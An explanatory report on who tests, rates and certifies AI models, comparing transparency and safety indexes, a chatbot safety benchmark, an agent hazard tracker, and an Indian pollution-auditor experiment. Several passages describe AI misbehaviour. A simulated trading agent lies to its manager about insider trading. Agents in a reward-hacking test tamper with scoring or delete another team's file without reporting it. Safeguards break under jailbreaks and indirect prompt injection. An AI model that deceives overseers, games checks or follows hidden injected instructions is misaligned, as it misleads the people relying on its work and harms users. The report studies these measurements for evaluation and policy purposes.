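# University and nonprofit certifiers of AI models: funding, access, independence and legitimacy

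## What does it mean to certify an AI model, and who does it?

An AI model is certified when a body independent of the company that built it formally states that the model meets a published standard. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell general-purpose models that write text and software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they publish their own accounts of how they tested them. Customers and governments also want assessments from outside the company. University centres, nonprofits, industry consortia and a few start-ups now provide them, and new laws in California and Illinois give outside auditors a formal role.

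"Tested", "rated", "audited" and "certified" mean different things, but news reports tend to use them almost interchangeably. This confusion can do harm. A hospital that buys a model because it topped a ranking may wrongly believe that somebody has checked it against a safety standard.

### Five activities and one coffee maker

Most of the vocabulary of certification comes from trade in physical goods. The standard dictionary is *Conformity assessment* (2020) from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write many of the world's technical standards. They use "conformity assessment" to mean the whole field of showing that an object fulfils stated requirements.

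An engineer testing an electric coffee maker measures how much current leaks through the casing and how hot the handle gets, and writes down the numbers. A test of an AI model, usually called an evaluation, might involve giving the model 500 programming problems and counting how many it solves. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, point out that a test does not include any statement that the product meets requirements. It only supplies evidence for such a statement.

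If a consumer magazine buys twelve coffee makers, scores each out of 100 and publishes a ranking, it has produced a rating. Readers learn which machine scored highest, but not whether it is safe enough, because the ranking has no pass mark. The magazine also decides for itself how to weigh taste against safety. Much of what outsiders publish about AI models is of this kind, and ISO/IEC do not list ratings among conformity assessment activities.

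An auditor, by contrast, needs a set of requirements before she arrives at the factory, so that she knows what to ask for. She then reads the production records and judges how far the factory fulfils those requirements. If a developer claims that it tested a model before release for help with biological weapons, an AI auditor might ask to see the test logs.

Certification comes when an independent body reviews the evidence, decides that the coffee maker meets the standard and puts its name to that decision. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires this for many kinds of electrical equipment that employers use. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a private laboratory tests the product against a published safety standard, inspects later production and authorises the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's registered mark. OSHA relies on organisations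 such as the American National Standards Institute for the product standards rather than writing its own.

Somebody then has to check the laboratory, which is called accreditation. OSHA, which calls it "recognition", reviews the laboratory's application, generally visits the site, publishes a preliminary finding for public comment, and then approves the laboratory for particular standards at particular sites. It audits the laboratories regularly and makes them apply for renewal every five years. The laboratories must be completely independent of the equipment's manufacturers and sellers, and of the employers who use it. OSHA says that recognition is a judgement about the laboratory and not an endorsement of the equipment.

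An honest, competent, accredited laboratory can correctly certify an unsafe product if the standard leaves out a hazard. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not of its heating element. A pot certified under that standard could still start a fire. Engineers at least know what the parts of a coffee pot are, but there is no agreed list of the parts of an AI model's behaviour that a safety standard would need to cover.

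A certificate is also not a licence, although governments can turn it into one. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification. In NTIA's view, voluntary certification could help buyers navigate the market, while mandatory certification before release would amount to licensing. NTIA thought it impractical to require such certification for every AI system, and noted the worry that licences protect established companies from newcomers.

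### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classifies checks by who performs them. A check is first-party if the product's maker performs it, second-party if someone with a user's interest in the product does, and third-party if the checker is independent of the maker and has no user interest. Certification in the strict sense is always third-party.

A maker can still make a formal statement about its own product, called a declaration. One example is the CE mark on goods in Europe, which OSHA describes as a sign that the manufacturer has declared that the product meets EU rules. Carnahan and Phelps say that declarations suit cases where a failure would do little damage, where there are penalties for selling bad products, or where somebody can take those products off the market. AI's closest equivalent is the system card, a developer's published report on its own tests and safeguards. Leading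 AI models fit those conditions rather badly, because the damage from a failure could be large and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them for download.

An outside consultant who acts for a company and under its control is still doing a first-party check, so the label "external evaluator" doesn't show which kind of check is being done unless one also knows who controls the work. ISO/IEC also place consumer advocacy organisations, and regulators acting to protect consumers, in the second-party group, because they represent users. On that reading, a nonprofit that campaigns for the public against AI risks might be a second-party checker, even if it takes no money from developers. Second-party checks can be the toughest, but independence from industry is not enough on its own to make an organisation a certifier.

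### Why buyers want a certificate

The seller of a model knows far more about it than the buyer does. This makes it hard for the buyer to identify good suppliers before the sale and to tell afterwards whether the supplier is keeping its promises. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) draws on management research to argue that certification can narrow this gap in knowledge.

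Buyers can judge many products by using them, as anyone can by tasting coffee. But some qualities stay hidden after purchase, and Cihon and colleagues distinguish two sorts. Credence attributes show up only as patterns across many observations. For example, a recruiter who uses a model to sort job applications sees one shortlist at a time and cannot tell whether the model marks women down, but a researcher can find out by feeding in thousands of matched applications. Outsiders need inside information to observe Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the model before release and whether it followed its own ethical rules while building it.

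This distinction largely explains what AI raters can and can't do. Black-box access lets a rater send a model inputs and read its outputs, but nothing more. That is often enough to measure a credence attribute, given enough time and money, but it is nearly useless for a Potemkin attribute. To check a Potemkin attribute, a rater needs documents, logs and people to question, which only the developer can provide.

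A certifier with that kind of access can examine a model on everyone's behalf and publish what it finds. This gives developers a reason to do the work, since they get credit for doing it and are caught if they skip it. This hopeful outcome depends on some demanding conditions.

The standard has to be valid, which means that meeting it brings about what people wanted. Cihon and colleagues call it means-ends decoupling when this fails, and the coffee pot with the certified cord is an example. One of their AI examples is a rule that makes developers use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. The rule becomes harmful once someone publishes a better dataset.

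Assessors have to be competent, independent and inquisitive. Otherwise, certificates stop matching the facts, which the paper calls symbol-substance decoupling. The remedies are to use qualified assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork, and to assess continuously instead of once.

Failing certification must also have consequences for the developer. If customers don't know or care about the certificate, a developer loses nothing by faking compliance or not applying. But the process can't be so burdensome that developers who would pass don't apply.

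There is some evidence that certification can work when these conditions hold. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, in which certified companies were more likely to have the management practices, and companies with the practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations. The paper also reports that companies with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more sincerely because they can afford to, so the kind of company that applies may explain some of the benefit.

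For AI, each condition is in doubt. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that technical standards for AI are still developing, and warns that certifying the methods of AI checkers could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It also found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Failing may also have few consequences, since the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), which followed two years of discussion among academics, companies and nonprofits, found limited market demand for certificates. The group also raised a more basic problem, which is that draft standards for managing AI often left open what "responsible" development means. It thought governments should settle that rather than standards committees.

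### The bodies that do the work

A rater is any organization outside the developer that publishes scores or grades of models or developers. The best-known raters, and the evaluators and institutes that work alongside them, are quite different kinds of organization, and several have changed their legal form as they grew.

- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models is a research centre inside Stanford University. It runs HELM, a public suite of model tests, and started an index of how much developers disclose about their models.
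- METR and Epoch AI are nonprofit evaluators. METR, formerly ARC Evals, began as a project of another nonprofit and now stands alone; it measures how far models can carry out tasks on their own. Epoch AI also started under another organisation's roof. It runs capability tests and tracks trends in computing power and cost.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that also campaigns. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it now grades developers in its AI Safety Index.
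- MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium whose members include chip makers, AI developers and universities. It publishes speed tests for AI hardware and a safety benchmark for chatbots, so some of its members make the products that it measures.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on how auditing of leading developers ought to function. It does not set out to be an auditor itself.
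- Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In 2025 its founders turned it into a company and raised venture capital.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is harder to classify. It started out under a nonprofit sponsor, but its legal form may have changed since, and readers who need to know whether it is a charity can check the register. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British government's testing body, describes a demonstration that Apollo built for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which a simulated trading agent acted on an insider tip and then frequently lied about it to its manager.

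Legal form matters because a company has investors who expect a return and a nonprofit does not. But it is a limited guide to independence, since a nonprofit can depend on a developer for access or money just as a company can. None of these organisations appears to be accredited to certify AI models.

### What exists in December 2026

Leading general-purpose models are often evaluated and rated but rarely certified. No accredited certifier appears to have certified any of them as safe.

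No company scored above C+ in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform in use, though the letter grades can look official. The scores are averages of expert opinion, based on public documents and survey answers from participating companies. The same article mentions an April 2026 UC Berkeley assessment that compared four developers' risk management with a list of recommended practices. That assessment isn't a certificate either, though its criteria make it look more like an audit.

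Certification in the strict sense exists only for organisations. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. UKAS has been developing accreditation for the bodies that issue these certificates. This is like certifying that a coffee-maker factory is well run. The certificate is worth having, and Cihon and colleagues judged that third-party certification of organisations was likely to be accurate because auditors have long experience with it. But a buyer cannot infer from it that a particular model will refuse to help with a cyberattack.

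Earlier attempts to certify AI systems themselves made little progress. Of the seven programmes and proposals that Cihon and colleagues reviewed in 2021, two certified people who had taken a course. Malta had launched a scheme for AI systems in 2020 but had not yet received an application. Australia's chief scientist had proposed another, but it had not been enacted. In 2024 the Certification Working Group described the AI certification ecosystem as "almost ready but not running yet". In September 2025 the British government judged that the market was not yet mature enough for certifying the methods AI checkers use or for accrediting the firms that do the checking. Its plan did not cover certifying AI products.

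The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested more leading models before release than most outsiders, has made the most direct statements about certification. In February 2024 it wrote that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and that it was not a regulator. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published later but before it took its current name in February 2025, says the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The paper still describes such evaluations as critical for verifying developers' claims and pushing developers to do better.

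The institute's account of its methods shows why it held back. A tester can observe what a model did, but can't easily find out the most it could do, because users may improve its performance with better instructions, extra training or new software tools. The institute admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure that maximum. Quick automated tests took a few days but had low accuracy, while the deepest assessments took several weeks, which a developer close to a launch may not allow. There were also no shared thresholds for deciding which results were too dangerous. A laboratory testing a coffee maker has few of these problems, because the voltage is known and the machine won't gain new abilities after it is sold.

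That judgement is now about two years old, and models and tests have both changed enormously since. The institute does not appear to have withdrawn it, and its later work gives little sign that it is about to. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's December 2025 report on trends in AI, said that the safeguards of every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. In October 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported new technical guidance from the institute on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their models. Neither is a new statement on certification, so this evidence is indirect.

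Even with better science, certifiers would still need access to the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, but notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A developer that expected to fail could withhold its model.

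## How are the main ratings made?

The best-known ratings depend less on a developer's cooperation than a government institute's tests do. Raters can read what a company has published and can usually pay to use its model like any other customer. Relying on these sources makes it hard for developers to block a bad grade, but also limits the evidence behind it.

### Counting disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their most important model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build other products on.) Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started the index in 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. Of these, 34 concern what goes into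 a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and how the company tests and releases it; and 36 concern what happens once people are using it.

A company earns the point by answering clearly, whether or not the answer reflects well on it. For example, one indicator covers the water used in the final training run, and a developer earns that point only by disclosing the amount, whether it is large or small.

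All the points count equally, so publishing a log of changes to the model is worth as much as publishing the results of risk tests. The only points that all 13 companies earned in the 2025 edition were the four for a change log, terms of use and two statements about permitted use. xAI and Midjourney share the lowest score, 14, so each earned only ten points beyond those four.

The team contacted 23 developers in April 2025 and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before.

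One company's excuse was that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another's was that its team was too busy. A third said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places.

Wan and colleagues thought the index needed Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Midjourney, so they scored these six companies even though none had sent a report. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined to send reports, and they avoided a score by doing so. It isn't obvious that Microsoft matters less than Midjourney, which the team included to represent image models.

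For the six companies, the researchers searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings by hand, and also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert had to check everything it found.

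Two team members then scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. That level of agreement is good, but slightly less so than it sounds, because the average score at this stage was about 31, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time.

Every company, including those that had not written a report, then saw its draft score and had a week to send a first response. Many exchanged long emails with the team or arranged meetings. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The final average was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage, though a few of the score changes were made by the team to keep its marking consistent.

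This is what should happen if the index is meant to get companies to publish more. But it makes the scores less useful for comparing companies, because each score depends partly on how many hours someone at the company was willing to spend on it.

The same problem affects the reports. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged about 54 points, against about 25 for the six that did not. Outsiders can overlook information that a company knows where to find, as the agent's extra finds show. A report can also make information public for the first time. In the 2024 edition, which introduced the reports, companies did this for an average of 16.6 indicators.

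Companies can earn points for information they don't have. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, but the team awards the point if the developer says so and names the supplier that does know. An outside researcher who finds no figure has no basis for awarding the point.

Writing a report clearly helps a company's score, but selection also accounts for some of the gap, since companies that like disclosure are more likely to agree to write one. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and would probably have done well under any procedure. Without IBM, the average for the report-writers drops to about 47. Anthropic, which sent no report, still finished ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

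IBM earned every point in the section on what goes into a model, and it disclosed an estimated cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. That model is small by the standards of the leading developers, which may make openness easier for IBM, since it has less to hide from competitors than a company spending billions on its next system.

#### Did companies really become more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has been reversed. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the criteria and the companies assessed changed between editions.

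In 2023 the team scored ten companies using only information that was already public. In 2024 it scored fourteen, all of which had written reports, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's improvement to the new information in those reports. In 2025 the team rewrote the questions, leaving only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones.

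Many of the new questions are harder. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several things the model could do, but the team came to think that phrases as vague as "text generation" were not worth rewarding. Companies now have to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. A company that published as much in 2025 as in 2024 could easily have lost points.

The team also scored four companies for the first time, and they did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, which is still below 58, but the fall would be roughly half as large.

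Some of the decline seems to be real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but stopped in 2025, and changes in the wording of questions can't explain that. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while IBM's and Writer's rose under the same stricter rules. So several large developers probably did become less open, but the averages don't show by how much.

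The scores also go out of date quickly. Each company chose its flagship model as of May 2025, so OpenAI's score covers its disclosures about o3, and Google's covers its disclosures about Gemini 2.5. The work took the team a year, and both companies have since replaced those models.

### A panel of seven

The Transparency Index gives a company a point for publishing its whistleblower policy, whether the policy is good or bad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge the policy's quality.

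For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. Its survey of the companies focused on subjects that public documents cover poorly, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. The institute sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI.

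Seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none, and the final scores are averages of the reviewers' assessments. The reviewers grade against absolute standards, so every company could fail.

Here, none of the 37 indicators is worth a fixed number of points, and each reviewer decides how much each one should count. Reviewers can therefore use judgement where a checklist would work badly. For example, Meta's written whistleblower policy looks reasonable, but the institute says that Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A reviewer can take both into account, but two reviewers who agree on all the facts can still give different grades.

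With only seven reviewers, a single reviewer could change the order of two companies with close scores. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, a gap of 0.27. If one reviewer had marked OpenAI a full letter lower across the board, its average would have dropped by one seventh of a point, or 0.14, and it would have stayed ahead. But if the same reviewer had also marked Google DeepMind a letter higher, the gap would have shifted by 0.29 and the two companies would have swapped places.

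A dispute about a single domain matters much less. If the six domains count equally, changing one reviewer's grade in one domain by one letter moves the overall score by 1/42, or about 0.02. An odd opinion on a narrow subject may therefore leave the order of the two companies unchanged, but one reviewer's strong general preference for one company over the other is enough to change it.

Readers can't tell whether anything like that happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. There is a decent argument for this, since an academic might hesitate to fail a company that hires her students if her grade were public. But the institute could publish the spread of the seven grades in each domain without saying who gave which, much as the Stanford team publishes how often its scorers disagreed.

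Six of the reviewers are academics, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Some reviewers campaign on AI issues. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal founded Evitable, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Alongside the grades, the institute printed a comment in which Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

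That doesn't make the grades wrong. People who care a lot about a subject tend to read the documents closely, and averaging dilutes any one person's views. But the index builds in positions that other experts would dispute. The institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, tells Anthropic to reverse its weakening of a pledge to pause development, and it credits OpenAI for calling for institutions that could slow AI down. The panel also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". A reader who thinks democracies need AI in their armed forces might grade that differently.

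Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than C- on existential safety.

The institute says that the ratings of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, none of which has published a safety framework, largely reflect China's regulations and not the companies' own leadership on safety. If so, the panel was partly grading the law where a company is based. That is reasonable for some purposes, because a safeguard benefits users whether or not the company wanted it. But it makes the ratings less useful for predicting what a company would do if the law changed.

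### Grading chatbots against other chatbots

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, grades chatbots rather than their makers. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate and bad specialist advice on subjects such as health. The benchmark has about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons sets half aside for practice and keeps the other half hidden for official tests, so that developers cannot train their models on the official prompts.

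Each chatbot gives 12,000 replies, which is a lot for people to read, so MLCommons uses a group of specially trained language models to decide whether each reply breaks the rules for its category. The chatbot's violation rate is the share of its replies that do.

MLCommons then turns the rate into one of five grades by comparing it with the rate for a reference system, which it builds from small models that anyone can download.

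| Grade | Violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all replies |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

In a made-up example, the reference system gives violating replies to 240 of 12,000 prompts, or 2%. A chatbot that gives 96 violating replies has a rate of 0.8%. That is 0.4 times the reference rate, so the chatbot is rated Very Good. It would need fewer than 12 violating replies to be rated Excellent.

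Now suppose that small models improve and MLCommons adopts a new reference system with a rate of 1%. The same chatbot, giving the same 96 bad replies, is now at 0.8 times the reference rate and drops to Good. This is sensible if the grade is meant to tell buyers how a product compares with the alternatives. It is strange for a safety standard, since nobody would downgrade a coffee maker because other coffee makers now leak less current.

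Errors by the automated judge can also change the grade. Suppose it wrongly flags one in every 200 harmless replies. The chatbot in the example then gains about 60 violations, for a total of about 156, and the original reference system goes from 240 to about 299. The ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and the chatbot falls from Very Good to Good, even though the judge's error rate was the same for both. False alarms hurt the safest models most, because those models have the fewest real violations.

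In the first results, no chatbot reached Excellent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was among those that got Very Good, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got Good. Those models are now far behind the frontier, so the results don't help anyone choose a chatbot today. Version 1.0 also tested only the reply to a single message. It therefore didn't test whether a chatbot would give in to someone who kept asking for help with a weapon, or whether a model running software on a user's behalf would do damage without writing anything offensive.

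### Watching agents cheat

On 2 December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The tracker appears to be Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which became public the day before.

Gray Swan is a company whose chief executive is Matt Fredrikson, one of its co-founders (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Another co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers but says it pays for the public ones itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

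Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests, run new models on them and publish the results in a tracker. They keep the questions private for the same reason MLCommons does. The tracker has 17 tests and reports on 78 models, but most models have not taken most of the tests. The two tests on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models each, and the one on cheating covers 20. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 8, so averaging each model's results would not produce a fair ranking.

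Many of the attacks come from public contests in which Gray Swan pays people to get models to misbehave. Gray Swan calls this the Arena, which is unrelated to the voting site of the same name. In the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages worked. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

#### How small is a small break rate?

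For the weapons tests, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In the chemical weapons tests, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, which can make the overall chance of success higher.

If every attempt had the same chance of working, independent of the others, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting through Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards after about 12 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra's after about 50. Contestants in November sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so 50 is not many. Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from failures, which improves their chances, but some requests may never work however often they try. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

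The number of attempts also matters when comparing figures. One test measured indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal writes that these attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts". This can't be right as written, because fourteen successes out of fifteen would be 93.3%. It probably means that 94.3% of attacks had worked at least once by the fifteenth try. Assuming again that attempts are independent, about 17% of individual attempts would succeed, which is still bad but much lower.

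#### The cheating test

The results that made the news come from a test of reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to look successful without doing the job properly. It might tamper with the program that scores its work or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

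The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
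| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Gray Swan's error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true figure could be nearly as low as that of OpenAI's best model or nearly as high as that of Google's best.

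There are only 25 scenarios, so each one counts for four percentage points. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others would score about 4%, and so would an agent that cheated about one time in 25 in all of them. A company could deal with the first agent by keeping it away from one kind of task, but it would have to watch the second all the time. Faisal says that Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, which should help to tell such agents apart. A careful buyer ought to look at that data before the overall score.

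The two models that cheated most in the table are not open-weight, although Whitehead's headline describes open models as "faring worst". That description may well be true on average or on other tests.

Gray Swan's commercial ties do not obviously explain the results. OpenAI's models took the first four places on cheating, which will make some people suspicious because Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. But Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more tests, yet its Nemotron model did very poorly on the indirect prompt injection test and was the easiest to break in the November contest.

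On 2 December, Gray Swan added a result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's own brand, so the company seems to be publishing scores for its own work alongside everyone else's. This is not a serious problem if readers can see the label, but a certifier in the strict sense could not do it.

### Do the grades agree?

The Transparency Index rates companies on disclosure, the AI Safety Index rates them on conduct as judged by seven experts, and the other two ratings measure how models behave in tests. The two company indexes agree fairly well, although they measure different things. Eight companies appear in both, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leading each time. The correlation between the eight companies' rankings on the two indexes is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

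The two ratings agree partly because the Future of Life Institute's panel works largely from public documents and gives credit for transparency, so a company that publishes nothing will do badly on both. The comparison also covers only eight companies, and the agreement has exceptions. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Meta on disclosure, but the panel gave DeepSeek a failing grade and ranked Meta fourth.

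Each grade is a poor guide to anything its rater didn't examine. IBM scored 95 because it answered nearly every question about Granite 3.3, and Granite's answers to someone planning a poisoning had no effect on the score. The AI Safety Index doesn't cover IBM. OpenAI's agent cheated least in Gray Swan's test, yet the company earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into its models. Those points cover matters such as where the training data came from and how much the model cost to build.

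Even two tests of behaviour can give opposite results, as Google's results on cheating and prompt injection show. There is also little reason to expect a chatbot's AILuminate grade to predict either result, because refusing to write something hateful is a different skill from leaving another team's files alone.

The most practical difficulty for a buyer is that a company index gives one grade to everything a company sells. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, but a customer could not have used either company index to choose between them.

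## Who pays the raters, and does it change their findings?

Gray Swan's results don't look obviously biased by its commercial ties, but nobody knows what it would have published with different customers. Testing for such an effect would require changing who pays some evaluators in a group and comparing the group's reports with the truth. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI raters, but four economists did it with pollution auditors in India.

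### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring yearly audits of its more polluting factories. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of a group of 473 factories, picked at random. The experiment covered two years of audits and made four changes:

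- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was usually less than it cost to take the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
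- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The old system was about as bad as everyone involved had told the researchers. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which made factories look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Some auditors probably took no readings at all.

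Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems. They reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers paid them, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed system than at those under the old one. This result is shakier than the one about false reports, because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within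 the limit barely changed.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part.

The old system also had safeguards that would look reasonable in an AI bill, but they did little to stop auditors from making up readings. The regulator certified the audit teams, re-examined them every two years, and could remove any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

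*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from 3ie, a nonprofit that funds such studies, describes how the researchers kept promoting the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The better-known warning comes from finance, where the seller of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that grades it. Before the 2008 crisis, these agencies gave top grades to bundles of mortgages that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged such bundles more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Another study found that the grades of an agency paid by sellers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the seller-paid agency had more business to lose.

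### What carries over to AI

The same incentive can easily arise in AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, which would renew the contract with 90% probability after a gentle report and 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $800,000 in expected income next year. If a lottery among four equally qualified evaluators decides who gets next year's contract, each has a 25% chance whatever it wrote, so a harsh report doesn't reduce its expected income.

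AI raters seem less likely to invent results, however. Gujarat's auditors reported mainly to a regulator that filed most of their reports away, whereas AI raters publish their findings, and rivals with an account can rerun many of the tests. A rater who wanted to please a developer would more plausibly do so through choices that nobody could call false, such as which tests to run, how many days to spend trying to break the safeguards, and whether to write "we found no evidence" or admit that the search was limited.

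Those choices are difficult to check with a second audit. A chimney emissions reading has a right answer, and so, roughly, does the share of 12,000 fixed prompts that a particular chatbot handles badly. But two honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

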